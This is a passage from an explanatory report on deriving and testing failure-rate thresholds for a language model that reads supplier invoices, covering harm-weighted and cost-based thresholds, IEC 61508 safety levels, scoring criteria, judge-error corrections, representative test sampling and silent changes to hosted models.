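So far, a misread amount and a misread account number have each counted as one failure. If the company overpays a supplier by $40, it can usually get the money back or deduct it from the next payment. But if it pays a stranger, it may lose the whole sum.

Suppose the company therefore decides that at most 0.01% of invoices may lead to a payment to the wrong account. The check misses 4% of misread account numbers, and 0.002% of payments go to the wrong account for reasons unrelated to the model. The threshold for misread account numbers is

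(0.0001 − 0.00002)/(0.04 − 0.00002) ≈ 0.2%

A model that misreads 0.8% of invoices meets the overall threshold of 0.9%. But if half of its errors are in the account number, it misreads 0.4% of account numbers, twice the limit for that field. About 0.018% of payments would then go to the wrong account, nearly double the rate the company accepts. Testing against only the overall threshold would not reveal this, because fewer errors in amounts can offset more errors in account numbers.

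Dong and colleagues draw a similar distinction for software that recognises traffic lights. They treat labelling a red light green as a safety failure and other mistakes as a matter of performance. Their results for an underwater vehicle show that an average can hide a large drop for one object. When they trained a second version of the vehicle's detector to withstand small disturbances in the image, its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell from 91.7% to 85.4%, but its score for the docking cage fell from 91.1% to 71.5%. That drop matters a great deal if the vehicle has to find the cage to return.

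Separate thresholds make the test more expensive because the company needs enough evidence for each one, so the company should group errors by the harm they do rather than by their technical cause. *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024), a guide to setting targets for safety functions, considers the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and their chance of avoiding or limiting it. For invoices, the size of the payment and the chance of recovering it would probably be enough to group the errors.

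### Setting the threshold from costs

The company can also do without T and ask at what failure rate it would be cheaper to have a clerk review every invoice. Let r be the cost of a review and L the average loss from a wrong payment. Without reviews, the model's errors cost p·a·L per invoice on average. If the clerk catches every error, reviewing is cheaper once p·a·L exceeds r, so the break-even failure rate is

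p = r/(a·L)

With r = $2, a = 10% and L = $1,500, this is about 1.3%. If the model fails less often, reviewing every invoice costs more than it saves.

This threshold is higher than the 0.9% derived from T because it is set by comparing average costs, without a limit on losses. At a failure rate of 1.2%, skipping reviews is cheaper, but the company would lose about $11,700 a year on wrong payments, more than the $9,000 it can afford. A company with a firm limit on losses needs the lower threshold, but one that only wants to minimise its average costs can use the higher one.

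The calculation assumes that the clerk never misses an error. If clerks miss a share m of the errors, a review saves less, and the break-even rate becomes r/(a·L·(1 − m)), or about 1.7% when m is 20%. This is one case where the company does have to measure how well people do the work.

Using one threshold for all invoices can also waste money. Suppose the model misreads 0.5% of invoices and each error loses the entire payment. The expected loss is then 0.5% of the invoice, which exceeds the $2 cost of a review for invoices above $400. The company could send those to a clerk and let the system pay the rest. Average costs are a poor guide for very large invoices, though, because a single loss might ruin the company before savings on other invoices could make up for it.

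### The bands in IEC 61508

A company that doesn't know what T should be might look for a number in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, reproduces as follows:

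| Level | Functions that rarely have to act: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Functions that act often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | at least 10⁻⁹, below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | at least 10⁻⁴, below 10⁻³ | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | at least 10⁻³, below 10⁻² | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | at least 10⁻², below 10⁻¹ | at least 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ |

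The lower ends of the SIL 4 bands are 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, which the IEC standard's introduction gives as the lowest failure measures that anyone can claim for a single system.

Some secondary sources confuse the two columns. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* lists the figures for failure on demand under the heading "Probability of dangerous failure per hour". Under that heading, the SIL 3 figure would allow a dangerous failure about every six weeks. The real limit for a SIL 3 system in continuous operation is less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which is more than 1,100 years.

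The invoice company could make the same mistake. Its T of 0.1% is 10⁻³, which looks like SIL 2. But the on-demand column is for functions that may sit idle for years, and the payment system handles 6,000 invoices a year. An error rate of 0.1% would mean six wrong payments a year, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is roughly 70 times the upper limit of SIL 1. The company therefore can't describe its system as SIL 2, but that doesn't make T too high, since the standard is mainly about harm to people and the environment.

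The standard also doesn't prescribe a level for any function, so the company has to choose its target through risk analysis. Part 5 gives example methods, including a matrix of severity levels and layer of protection analysis, which IEC classes as semi-quantitative. Layer of protection analysis gives credit for successive safeguards, much as the formula for p\* gives credit for the check.

A company also can't earn a level just by counting failures in a test. The IEC holds that engineers generally can't quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from design faults rather than wear. Instead, a developer may claim to have met the target after fulfilling all the standard's requirements. A model's errors don't come from wear either, but the company can still estimate how often they will occur in use. Even if a model misreads a particular invoice every time, how often such invoices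 arrive is a matter of chance, and the company can estimate that by testing on a representative sample. The test doesn't earn a certificate under IEC 61508, but it gives an estimate of p for one use, which is all the formula needs.

### Why 95% is not a default

A manager who skips the derivation might ask for 95% accuracy because it sounds strict. In the invoice system, a model that misreads 5% of invoices would cause wrong payments on about 0.5% of them, or 31 a year instead of six, at a cost of about $46,000. If the check missed only 1% of the model's errors, the company could accept a model failure rate of 9.1%, and demanding 95% accuracy might make it reject an adequate model.

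The number 95% is also used as a confidence level, which has a different meaning. A company can require 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 0.9% of invoices. The 0.9% limit comes from the needs of the system, and the 95% is how strong the evidence must be that the model meets that limit.

In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) at the investment company BlackRock made an early attempt to set thresholds for language models by a procedure rather than by habit. They borrowed from the way banks manage the risks of their financial models. They proposed that a company first identify the application's risks and how much risk its stakeholders will accept, then collect labelled examples, and only then set a threshold statistically.

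Their threshold, though, is a cut-off on a score for individual answers, not a maximum failure rate. The score in their example was faithfulness, which measures how well a source text supports an answer. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model of the time, to score 7,703 answers that people had labelled as hallucinated or not, and tested several ways of choosing the cut-off on those answers.

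With one scoring tool and one of the simpler methods, a target level of 95% gave a cut-off of zero, which lets every answer through. Conformal prediction worked better. It gives each answer a set of possible labels and controls how often the set includes the right one. But with another tool, its best-performing version gave the same cut-off for the 90%, 95% and 97.5% levels. At that cut-off, about 63% of answers received both labels, so they couldn't be classified as hallucinated or not.

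Sarmah and colleagues translate a tolerance of 5% hallucinations into a "confidence level" of 95%, which is hard to defend. In some of their methods, a 95% confidence level means that 95% of the good answers pass. That limits how many good answers the company throws away, but not how many hallucinated ones it accepts. They suggest questionnaires and hypothetical choices for finding the stakeholders' tolerance but otherwise leave the method open, and they mention costs only in passing.

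Zhao's 2026 acceptance rule avoids the confusion by limiting the failure rate directly, but a company that adopts it still has to replace the hypothetical limit with one derived from its own system.

A score like faithfulness could still be useful to the invoice company as an additional check after the model. The cut-off would then affect a, and the company can find out how strict it needs to be by solving the formula for a instead of p:

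a = b + (T − b)/p

If the model misreads 1.5% of invoices, the checks may together miss at most 6% of those errors. The existing check misses 10%, so the company would need a cut-off at which the new check catches at least 40% of the errors the existing one misses.

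## Defining and scoring a failure

A threshold of 0.9% is only useful if someone can decide, for each output, whether the model failed. That can be hard even for a single number. Suppose an invoice totals $1,080 and offers 2% off for payment within ten days, and the model returns 1,080. That is correct if the payment code works out discounts itself, but if the code pays whatever the model returns, the model should have returned 1,058.40.

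The invoice alone doesn't settle this, so the company has to write a pass-fail criterion based on what the next part of the system needs. For the invoice reader, an output might be correct if

- the amount equals the total payable before any early-payment discount, to the cent, and
- the account number matches the one on the invoice digit for digit, ignoring spaces.

Two people can try out a criterion by applying it separately to the same fifty outputs. Where their verdicts differ, the criterion probably needs another sentence. The company should finish this before the real test, because a tester who already knows the failure count will find it easy to excuse a few borderline cases.

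### Criteria for different kinds of output

Fixed fields are the easiest to score, since a short program can compare them with the reference labels, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) counts "United States" as wrong where the label is "American", and marks correct list items wrong if they are in a different order. That makes sense if the next program looks the value up in a fixed list, but it is too strict if a person will read the answer. In the payment system, "1,080.00" and "1080" are the same amount, while a letter O in place of a zero makes the account number useless.

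With classifications, comparing the output to the correct label is trivial, and the difficulty is in defining the categories. For example, a model that sorts incoming mail might receive a supplier's second reminder with the original invoice reprinted below it. If the system pays everything labelled "invoice", the criterion should count this letter as a reminder, or the company might pay twice.

Code usually counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. This is easy to check but can give the wrong verdict. A program that the model writes to convert a supplier's files may pass every test and then crash on the first credit note because no test included a negative amount. Tests can also be too strict, for instance by requiring a column order that the next program ignores.

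Free text is the hardest output to score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) shows how loosely researchers have defined even a familiar quality like fluency. Human raters for the SummEval benchmark were given a short definition of fluency and compared five summaries at a time, scoring each from 1 to 5. When researchers later had language models rate the same summaries, one team wrote its own definition and used a scale of 1 to 3, and another gave no definition.

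The rules for what makes a reply to a supplier unacceptable should be specific enough to check against a record. One example is "the reply must not promise a payment date that differs from the one in the payment system".

### Valid format is not correct content

Software can check automatically whether an output is in the required format, but this is a poor measure of success. When Singh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 extract information from text, 99.97% of its outputs were valid JSON (a standard format for structured data) with the required fields, but only 82.5% of the values were correct and only 48.6% of the records were entirely correct. Many of the tasks required combining facts from several passages, so they were harder than reading an invoice. The company behind the benchmark also ranks its own model in it, but that has little bearing on GPT-5.4's results.

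Other datasets show the same gap. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), annotators reviewed 100 outputs that all had the required structure and changed 272 of the 858 values. In *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, two small models returned the correct structure but left 52% and 27% of the fields empty.

Many model providers offer a mode that forces the output into a given format. This doesn't make the content correct, and *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that accuracy can fall. In a small comparison of three models, Singh and colleagues found that enforcing the format changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

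In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (August 2026) measured format and success separately in a three-stage pipeline. The study used 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance regulator, each in four versions: one with clean evidence, one compressed so that details were lost, one with pieces missing and one with conflicting information. The language model GLM-5.2 made a decision on each version, audited the decision and then handled the escalation, in 720 calls total.

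| Evidence | Valid format (decision, audit, escalation) | Counted as successful (same stages) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 51%, 52%, 42% | 51%, 52%, 42% |
| Compressed | 85%, 80%, 72% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Pieces missing | 58%, 68%, 53% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Conflicting | 79%, 88%, 63% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

An operator who monitored only the format would have thought that the pipeline improved when the evidence got worse. But the zeros don't show how often the model's answers were wrong. An output counted as successful only if its format was valid and the model's own verdict in it was positive, and nobody independently checked the content. With poor evidence, a negative verdict may well be the right response. Rahman also tested only one model in one run, and the rise in valid format when pieces were missing could be due to chance. The study is still good evidence that format can improve while another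 measure collapses.

### Abstentions, partial answers and late answers

The model may also decline to answer, leave a field blank or respond too late. Suppose that out of 1,000 test invoices, the model reads 960 correctly and misreads 8. It declines to read another 20, leaves out the account number on 7 and takes too long on 5. The failure rate depends on how the company treats the last 32:

| Scoring rule | Failures | Failure rate |
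| --- | --- | --- |
| Only wrong answers count | 8 of 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Only wrong answers count, and the 32 are left out of the total | 8 of 968 | 0.83% |
| Anything except a complete, correct and punctual answer counts | 40 of 1,000 | 4.0% |

The 0.9% threshold limits wrong payments per invoice received. If the system sends all 32 declined invoices to a clerk, they can't cause a wrong payment, so the threshold applies to the 0.8% rate, which includes them in the total. Leaving them out makes little difference here, but if the model declined half of all invoices, leaving those out would double the calculated failure rate.

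A model could keep its failure rate low by declining anything difficult, so the company also needs the target for held invoices. The system would hold all 32 invoices that the model declined, plus about 29 of the 960 that it read correctly and about 7 of the 8 that it misread. That makes 68 in 1,000, more than the 50 that the clerks can handle, so the model would miss this target even though it would meet the one for failures.

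Whether a blank is harmless depends on what the next program does with it. If the payment code fills in the account it last used for that supplier, a blank can lead to a wrong payment when the supplier has changed banks. The tester should then count the blank as a failure.

Partial credit can make a model look much better than it is. On Singh and colleagues' text tasks, GPT-5.4 appears to fail 11% of the time if partly correct values earn partial credit, 17.5% if each value must match exactly, and 51% if the whole record must be right. The invoice reader should get no credit for one correct field out of two.

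Counting late answers as failures requires a deadline, which again comes from the next part of the system, such as the time of the daily payment run. Calls that never return an answer belong in the total too. Rahman excluded seven of the 720 calls because of connection errors and timeouts, which is reasonable in a study of output format. In a reliability test where a missing answer counts as a failure, those seven calls alone would give a failure rate of about 1%.

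To test whether a model declines when it should, the company needs unreadable invoices. Making these is harder than it sounds. The reading benchmark SQuAD2.0 includes questions that its passages can't answer, but Vendrow and colleagues found that many of these questions were ambiguous or nonsensical, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Real photographs that the clerks couldn't read would make better test cases.

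### Correcting for scoring errors

Even with a clear criterion, the scoring itself can be wrong. The scorer may be a person, a program or another language model. As in the eye-disease trial, two figures describe its accuracy: *sensitivity* (Se), here the share of real failures that it flags, and *specificity* (Sp), the share of correct outputs that it passes. The share of outputs that it flags is then

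observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose the model's true failure rate is exactly 0.9%, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The observed rate is 0.009 × 0.9 + 0.991 × 0.01, or 1.8%. For 10,000 invoices, this gives:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model failed | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Model was correct | 99 | 9,811 | 9,910 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

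A scorer that wrongly marks 1% of correct outputs as failures makes the model seem to fail twice as often as it does, because there are 110 times as many correct outputs as failures. False alarms make up 55% of the recorded failures.

Scoring errors can also make the failure rate look too low. If the scorer misses half of the failures and never raises a false alarm, a model that fails on 1.5% of invoices will appear to fail on 0.75%, and the company might accept the model.

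If Se and Sp are known, solving the equation for p removes the bias:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.018 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.9%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that score other models. (They define sensitivity by correct answers instead of failures, so their Se and Sp are swapped.)

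The company has to estimate Se and Sp by having people carefully label some outputs and comparing their labels with the scorer's verdicts. Small errors in these estimates can change the company's decision about the model. If the true specificity were 99.5%, an observed rate of 1.8% would mean that p is about 1.5%. If it were 98.5%, p would be about 0.3%. The company would reject the model at 1.5% but might accept it at 0.3%.

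The final confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty about the scorer. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate, which in the notation used here is

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of test outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and failed outputs that people labelled to calibrate the scorer. With 10,000 test invoices, 1,000 correct calibration outputs and 100 failed ones, an estimate of 0.9% has a 95% margin of about ±0.75 percentage points. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about false alarms, so testing ten times as many invoices would only reduce it to about ±0.70.

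### Errors in the reference labels

A program that compares two fields makes mistakes only when the labels are wrong. If the clerk who typed the labels got 1% of them wrong, the program will flag about 1% of the model's correct answers as failures, which gives the 99% specificity in the example.

Published benchmarks have the same problem. Vendrow and colleagues checked 300 arithmetic word problems from a benchmark called SVAMP. They removed 27 questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answers to three more. The models averaged 18.8 errors before the clean-up and 4.3 after it, so flaws in the benchmark had caused 77% of the recorded errors. The apparent failure rate fell from 6.3% to 1.6%. On GSM8K, another set of word problems, flaws in the benchmark caused about half of the errors. Three logic benchmarks with program-generated questions had far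 fewer flaws, and the researchers found none in two of them.

To find bad labels without inspecting every question, they gave each question to several models and checked by hand only those where at least one model's answer differed from the label. The company could do the same with its test invoices, but this method misses cases where the model and the label share an error. If a smudged 3 looks like an 8 to both the clerk and the model, the program records a correct answer. Rechecking only the disagreements can therefore lower the measured failure rate but not raise it. The company should also recheck a random sample of the invoices on which the model and the label agree.

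The company can't remove ambiguous questions in the same way, though, because ambiguous invoices count towards p, as illegible ones do. It can instead ask the supplier what the invoice meant, or decide that the correct response is to decline.

### Language models as judges

For free text, people would have to read every output, so many testers have another language model do the scoring. This judge's mistakes need the same correction. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for showing that a failure rate is below a threshold when a model does the scoring. The test adjusts the threshold instead of the estimate. With the sensitivity and specificity above, a limit of 0.9% on real failures becomes a limit of 1.8% on flagged outputs, which is then lowered to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

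They also derive a condition for when this works better than ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. The condition is hard to meet when the threshold is strict. If the true failure rate is 0.3% and the threshold is 0.9%, the judge in the example falls well short. To meet the condition, even a judge that caught 99% of failures would have to raise false alarms on fewer than about one in 400 correct outputs. These figures are rough because the derivation relies on approximations that Feng and colleagues say may be imprecise when failures are rare.

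Their test uses the human labels only to calibrate the judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, also uses them in the estimate, with the judge's ratings filling in for outputs that nobody reviewed. The number of human reviews needed depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. At an R² of 0.70, 65 human reviews and 2,000 judge ratings are as informative as 200 human reviews. Adding more judge ratings hardly helps, because matching that precision still takes at least 60 human reviews.

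A judge for rare failures will usually have a much lower R². The judge in the example has an R² of only about 0.40 because so many of its flags are false alarms, even though it seems accurate. The company would still need people to label at least 3,000 outputs to match a test with 5,000 human-labelled outputs.

Smaller label counts in the literature usually come from less demanding problems. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration labels are enough for a confidence interval just under ten percentage points wide, which is useless for a threshold of 0.9%. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of human labels needed by 32.5% by carefully choosing which outputs people label. However, it estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores, and it accepts some bias in return for a smaller average error. An acceptance test can't make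 that trade unless something else guarantees that its upper bound is valid.

The company can use its reviewers more efficiently by having them read every output the judge flags, 180 of the 10,000 in the example, and remove the false alarms. They also need to read a random sample of the other 9,820 to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

A judge's calibration on one model may not hold for the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges score answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and calculated Se + Sp − 1 for each pairing. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether an answer is right. One judge's value on mathematics questions was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.67 for Qwen, but on biology questions it was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. Because the correction divides by this number, a value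 of 0.18 magnifies any calibration error more than fivefold. In one biology comparison, using the same calibration for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. If the company replaces its model, it should recalibrate the judge on the new model's outputs.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these corrections assume that there is a right answer. Lee and colleagues state openly that they assume people agree or that a predefined procedure resolves their disagreements. That is reasonable for account numbers but much less so for replies to suppliers. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement may be due to errors by the judge, but Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human judgments are often too inconsistent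 to serve as a standard.

Suppose two experienced accountants review 1,000 drafted replies, and the company's threshold for unacceptable replies is 1%. The accountants both reject 4 replies and disagree about another 26. The failure rate is 0.4% if a failure requires both to object and 3% if one objection is enough. A larger test would estimate both rates more precisely, but the company would still have to decide what counts as unacceptable before it could tell which rate to compare with the threshold.

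Sometimes the decision doesn't depend on the disputed cases. If the failure rate is clearly below 1% even when every disputed reply counts as a failure, the company can accept the model. If it is clearly above 1% even when none of them count as failures, the company can reject it.

Otherwise, the company can make the criterion more specific or name someone whose verdict is final. The verdict should follow the standard used to set the system target. If the company set that target by counting replies that led to formal complaints, the reviewer should judge whether a reply would lead to one and disregard one accountant's preference for a warmer tone.

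If reasonable experts still disagree after that, the company has to know how often. A threshold of 1% is hard to defend when two qualified reviewers differ on 2.6% of the replies. The company could then reasonably ask whether the model's verdicts or replies differ from the experts' more than the experts differ from each other, but answering that requires measuring people on the same task, so the company would need a human baseline.

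## Testing on the inputs and configuration that will be used

Once the company can score an output, it has to choose which invoices to test, and that choice can decide whether the model passes. Suppose the model misreads 0.2% of clean invoices (PDFs straight from a supplier's accounting software) and 6% of scans. If 10% of the company's invoices are scans, the failure rate is

p = 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 6% = 0.78%

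and the model meets the 0.9% threshold. If 25% are scans, it is

p = 0.75 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 6% = 1.65%

and the model fails. The system would then make ten or eleven wrong payments a year instead of five, although nobody has changed the model. The break-even point is a scan share of about 12%.

The failure rate depends on the operational profile even within one company. In an example from Zhao, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The model's estimated reliability changed substantially when Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weighted the two tests by different assumed profiles.

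### Where the test invoices come from

The best source of test inputs is usually the company's own archive. A random sample of last year's invoices contains scans, credit notes and odd layouts in roughly the right proportions, and nobody has to think of them in advance. If 600 of last year's 6,000 invoices were scans, the margin of error on the 10% share is about 0.8 percentage points, so the share is safely below 12% as long as next year resembles last year.

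A company that has just started keeping a log knows much less. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sorts demands into groups of similar difficulty and uses a usage log to estimate each group's share as a range. If m of M logged invoices are scans, the expected share of scans under its statistical model is between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to assumptions made before seeing the log. With s = 2 and four scans among 40 invoices, the range is 9.5% to 14.3%. The failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.75% to 1.03%, so the company can't tell whether the model passes, even if it knows the exact failure rates for clean invoices and scans.

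Archives also have gaps. They can't include invoices from a supplier who signs up next month, and if the clerks filed difficult invoices somewhere else, a sample from the main folder will be too easy. Zhao adds that important groups may appear rarely in the records and that privacy rules may limit what the tester can use.

An archived invoice may differ from what the model receives. Suppose a small program splits e-mails with several attachments into separate invoices before the model reads them. If it sometimes cuts off the last page, where the total is, a test on complete invoices from the archive will miss the resulting errors. The tester can avoid this by replaying the original e-mails through the current splitter and giving the model the output. But replay can't show how a new office scanner would alter a paper invoice if the company kept only an old scan of it. Replay can also give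 the model the wrong input if the replayed parts of the system look up data that has changed since, such as a supplier's address.

If scans cause most of the failures, testing a random sample wastes effort on clean invoices. The company can instead use stratified sampling, testing 500 scans and 500 clean invoices and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of actual use. If 10% of invoices are scans, this estimates p about as precisely as testing 1,700 invoices in their natural proportions. Without the weighting, the result would be about 31 failures in 1,000, or 3.1%, which is four times the true rate.

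Keeping the two groups separate also lets the company recalculate p without running the model again if the share of scans rises to 25%. This works only if the new scans are like the old ones. If the increase comes from one supplier who faxes everything, the 6% may no longer apply.

Reweighting also can't make up for a kind of invoice the test left out. If 0.5% of invoices are phone photographs and nobody tested any, p could be anywhere from 0.78% to 1.28%. The company would have to show that the model misreads fewer than about a quarter of the photographs. Even a small test could easily show this if the model reads photographs reasonably well.

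**Synthetic invoices.** The tester can also make up invoices, for example with a total of zero or two account numbers. These are useful for finding faults, but someone has to decide how many of each kind to make, so the share that the model gets wrong is weak evidence about p. Synthetic invoices also tend to lack the staple holes, stamps and handwritten corrections that make real ones hard to read.

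A similar problem arises when the tester varies real inputs. Zhao cites an experiment in which changes of prompt format that kept the meaning the same moved the accuracy of an old Llama model by up to 76 percentage points. That shows that format can matter enormously, but the effect on p depends on how often each format occurs. A random sample of real invoices already contains this variation in the right proportions, so the company shouldn't add a separate penalty for it. (No sample of ordinary invoices says how often the model would fail on forged ones, since a forger chooses the inputs.)

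### When a component test goes stale

Even a good set of test inputs can stop matching what the component receives. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, propose a way to measure this in systems with several stages. They call a component test *distribution-faithful* if its inputs are distributed much like the outputs that the previous stage produces in real use:

D_KL(P_prod ‖ P_eval) < δ

P_prod is the distribution of the previous stage's outputs in production, P_eval is the distribution of the test inputs, and δ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical, about 0.09 if 25% of production invoices are scans but only 10% of test invoices are, and infinite if production includes a kind of invoice that the test lacks.

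To find out where a mismatch matters most, they measure how strongly each stage reacts to changes in the previous stage's output. For each pair of runs, they divide the difference between the later stage's outputs by the difference between the earlier stage's outputs. The average of this ratio is the sensitivity, σ. The measure of difference depends on the type of output, such as 0 or 1 for whether two categories match or differ, or a score for how far apart two texts are in meaning. A stage with σ above 1 amplifies changes, and one with σ below 1 dampens them.

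Nilayam and Nayak tested the method on two conversational systems that companies use in production:

- System P rewrites and classifies a user's request, searches for information, and then plans and writes a reply, repeating the planning step up to five times. They recorded 1,500 traces (logs of every stage's output in one run) by running 500 requests three times each. They also made 3,183 comparisons in which they deliberately changed an early stage's output.
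- System Q has a fast and a slow planner working in parallel, followed by a search, a stage that reorders the search results and a stage that writes the reply. They recorded 1,497 traces from 209 distinct requests, which gave 24,693 pairs of runs with the same input.

They also ran a public question-answering system to check that the method works elsewhere. In total, they collected more than 8,200 traces and made more than 32,000 comparisons.

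In System P, only two of the six connections amplified changes, both slightly (σ of 1.13 and 1.07). System Q was far more volatile, with a σ of 9.0 between the fast planner and the reordering stage. The reordering stage was also the noisiest in the system, and the stage after it dampened most of the variation (σ of 0.34), so the team suspected that reordering added little. The replies improved when they removed it.

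An average σ can hide wide variation. For System P's connection from rewriting to search, the mean was 1.13 but the median was only 0.65. Most changes to the request faded, while a few altered the search results drastically. σ measures how much outputs change, not whether they get better or worse, so it can't be used as a failure rate.

The stale test was in System P. Someone had doubled the number of passages the search retrieved, from 10 to 20, without updating the expected answers used to test the individual stages. Those answers could now cover at most half of what the search returned. The researchers found unusually large gaps between actual and expected outputs in three stages, but only in the fields that listed retrieved passages. This suggested that the test data was at fault, and the team rebuilt it. According to Nilayam and Nayak, testing the whole system had not revealed the problem,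 and testing each stage separately would have led the team to blame the stages.

This example shows convincingly that a small change can spoil several component tests at once, but the evidence for the measure itself is weaker. The formal definition compares distributions of inputs, while the experiments compared each actual output with its expected answer. A large gap could therefore mean either that the test data is out of date or that the model is wrong, and people had to investigate to find out which. Both researchers work at ServiceNow, a software vendor, and they don't name the two production systems or report scores after the repair.

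### Which changes void a result

Zhao counts filters, caching (reusing stored results) and routing (deciding which server or model handles a request) as part of the configuration, along with the model and its prompt. If the invoice reader's prompt includes the supplier's previous invoice as an example, the collection of old invoices, which changes every day, is also part of the configuration.

Zhao separates changes to the configuration from changes to the operational profile or the scoring, since each can invalidate a different part of the evidence. For the invoice reader, this saves some work:

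| What changes | What the company has to redo |
| --- | --- |
| The mix of suppliers | Recalculate p with the new shares, and test any new kind of invoice |
| The scanner or the program that splits e-mails | Replay the original inputs through the new version and test the model on the results |
| The model version, prompt, settings, tools or retrieved data | Test the model again, and check whether the purchase-order check still catches as many of its errors |
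| The serving set-up, such as the hardware or the numerical precision of the model's weights | Test the model again |
| The pass-fail criterion or the scorer | Score the stored outputs again, without rerunning the model |

### A prompt study from January 2026

People often change prompts without retesting, because a clearer or more detailed prompt seems unlikely to do harm. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested this assumption on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. There were three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data (including from invoices), answering questions from supplied passages with citations, and following instructions about format or when to refuse. Each model attempted every case once with each of five prompts. Qwen passed the following number of cases out of 30:

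| Prompt | Extraction | Answers with citations | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 4 | 26 | 20 |
| Short general instruction added | 4 | 24 | 20 |
| Generic rules added | 22 | 9 | 17 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 |
| General guidance written not to conflict with the task | 25 | 21 | 23 |

The generic rules made Qwen much better at extraction and much worse at answering with citations. Someone who tested them only on extraction would have thought they were a clear improvement. With the same rules, Llama's score for answers with citations rose from 19 to 22, so a prompt that works for one model may need retesting on another.

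Much of the gain in extraction came from better formatting. With the baseline prompt, the models often added explanations or formatting marks around the data, which counted as a failure. The citation test was rough because it only checked for citation marks and expected words. Commey wrote both the prompts and the tests, used many cases generated from templates, and presents the results only as a demonstration. With 30 cases, small differences could easily be due to chance, but a fall from 26 to 9 is too large for that.

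A suite this small is practical to run after every edit, but it can't replace the full test. If an edit raised the invoice reader's failure rate from 0.78% to 1.65%, a test on 30 representative invoices would still have a 61% chance of showing no failures.

### Hosted models can change without notice

Most companies call a model on a provider's servers, so the provider can change the configuration without telling them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes including further training, a new system prompt, quantization (storing the model's weights less precisely to save money) and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Infrastructure faults can also affect the output. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

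*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model developers disclose about such changes. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five document a name that lets a customer stay on one fixed version. The other four developers' names may be aliases, which the provider can point to a different version. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024.

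The invoice company should use a pinned name if it can, though the provider might still alter a filter or the routing without changing the name. None of the nine developers published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model being served is the one described in its safety evaluations. Six also have terms that restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses, so the company should read its contract before running thousands of test invoices.

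Abraham and Bucknall's results on disclosure don't show how often models change, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. The researchers monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) from ten providers for over four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little, so the researchers flagged a change only when the average shifted far more than usual.

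The monitoring detected 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. An open model therefore gives the company a fixed configuration only if the company runs the model itself or trusts the host not to change it.

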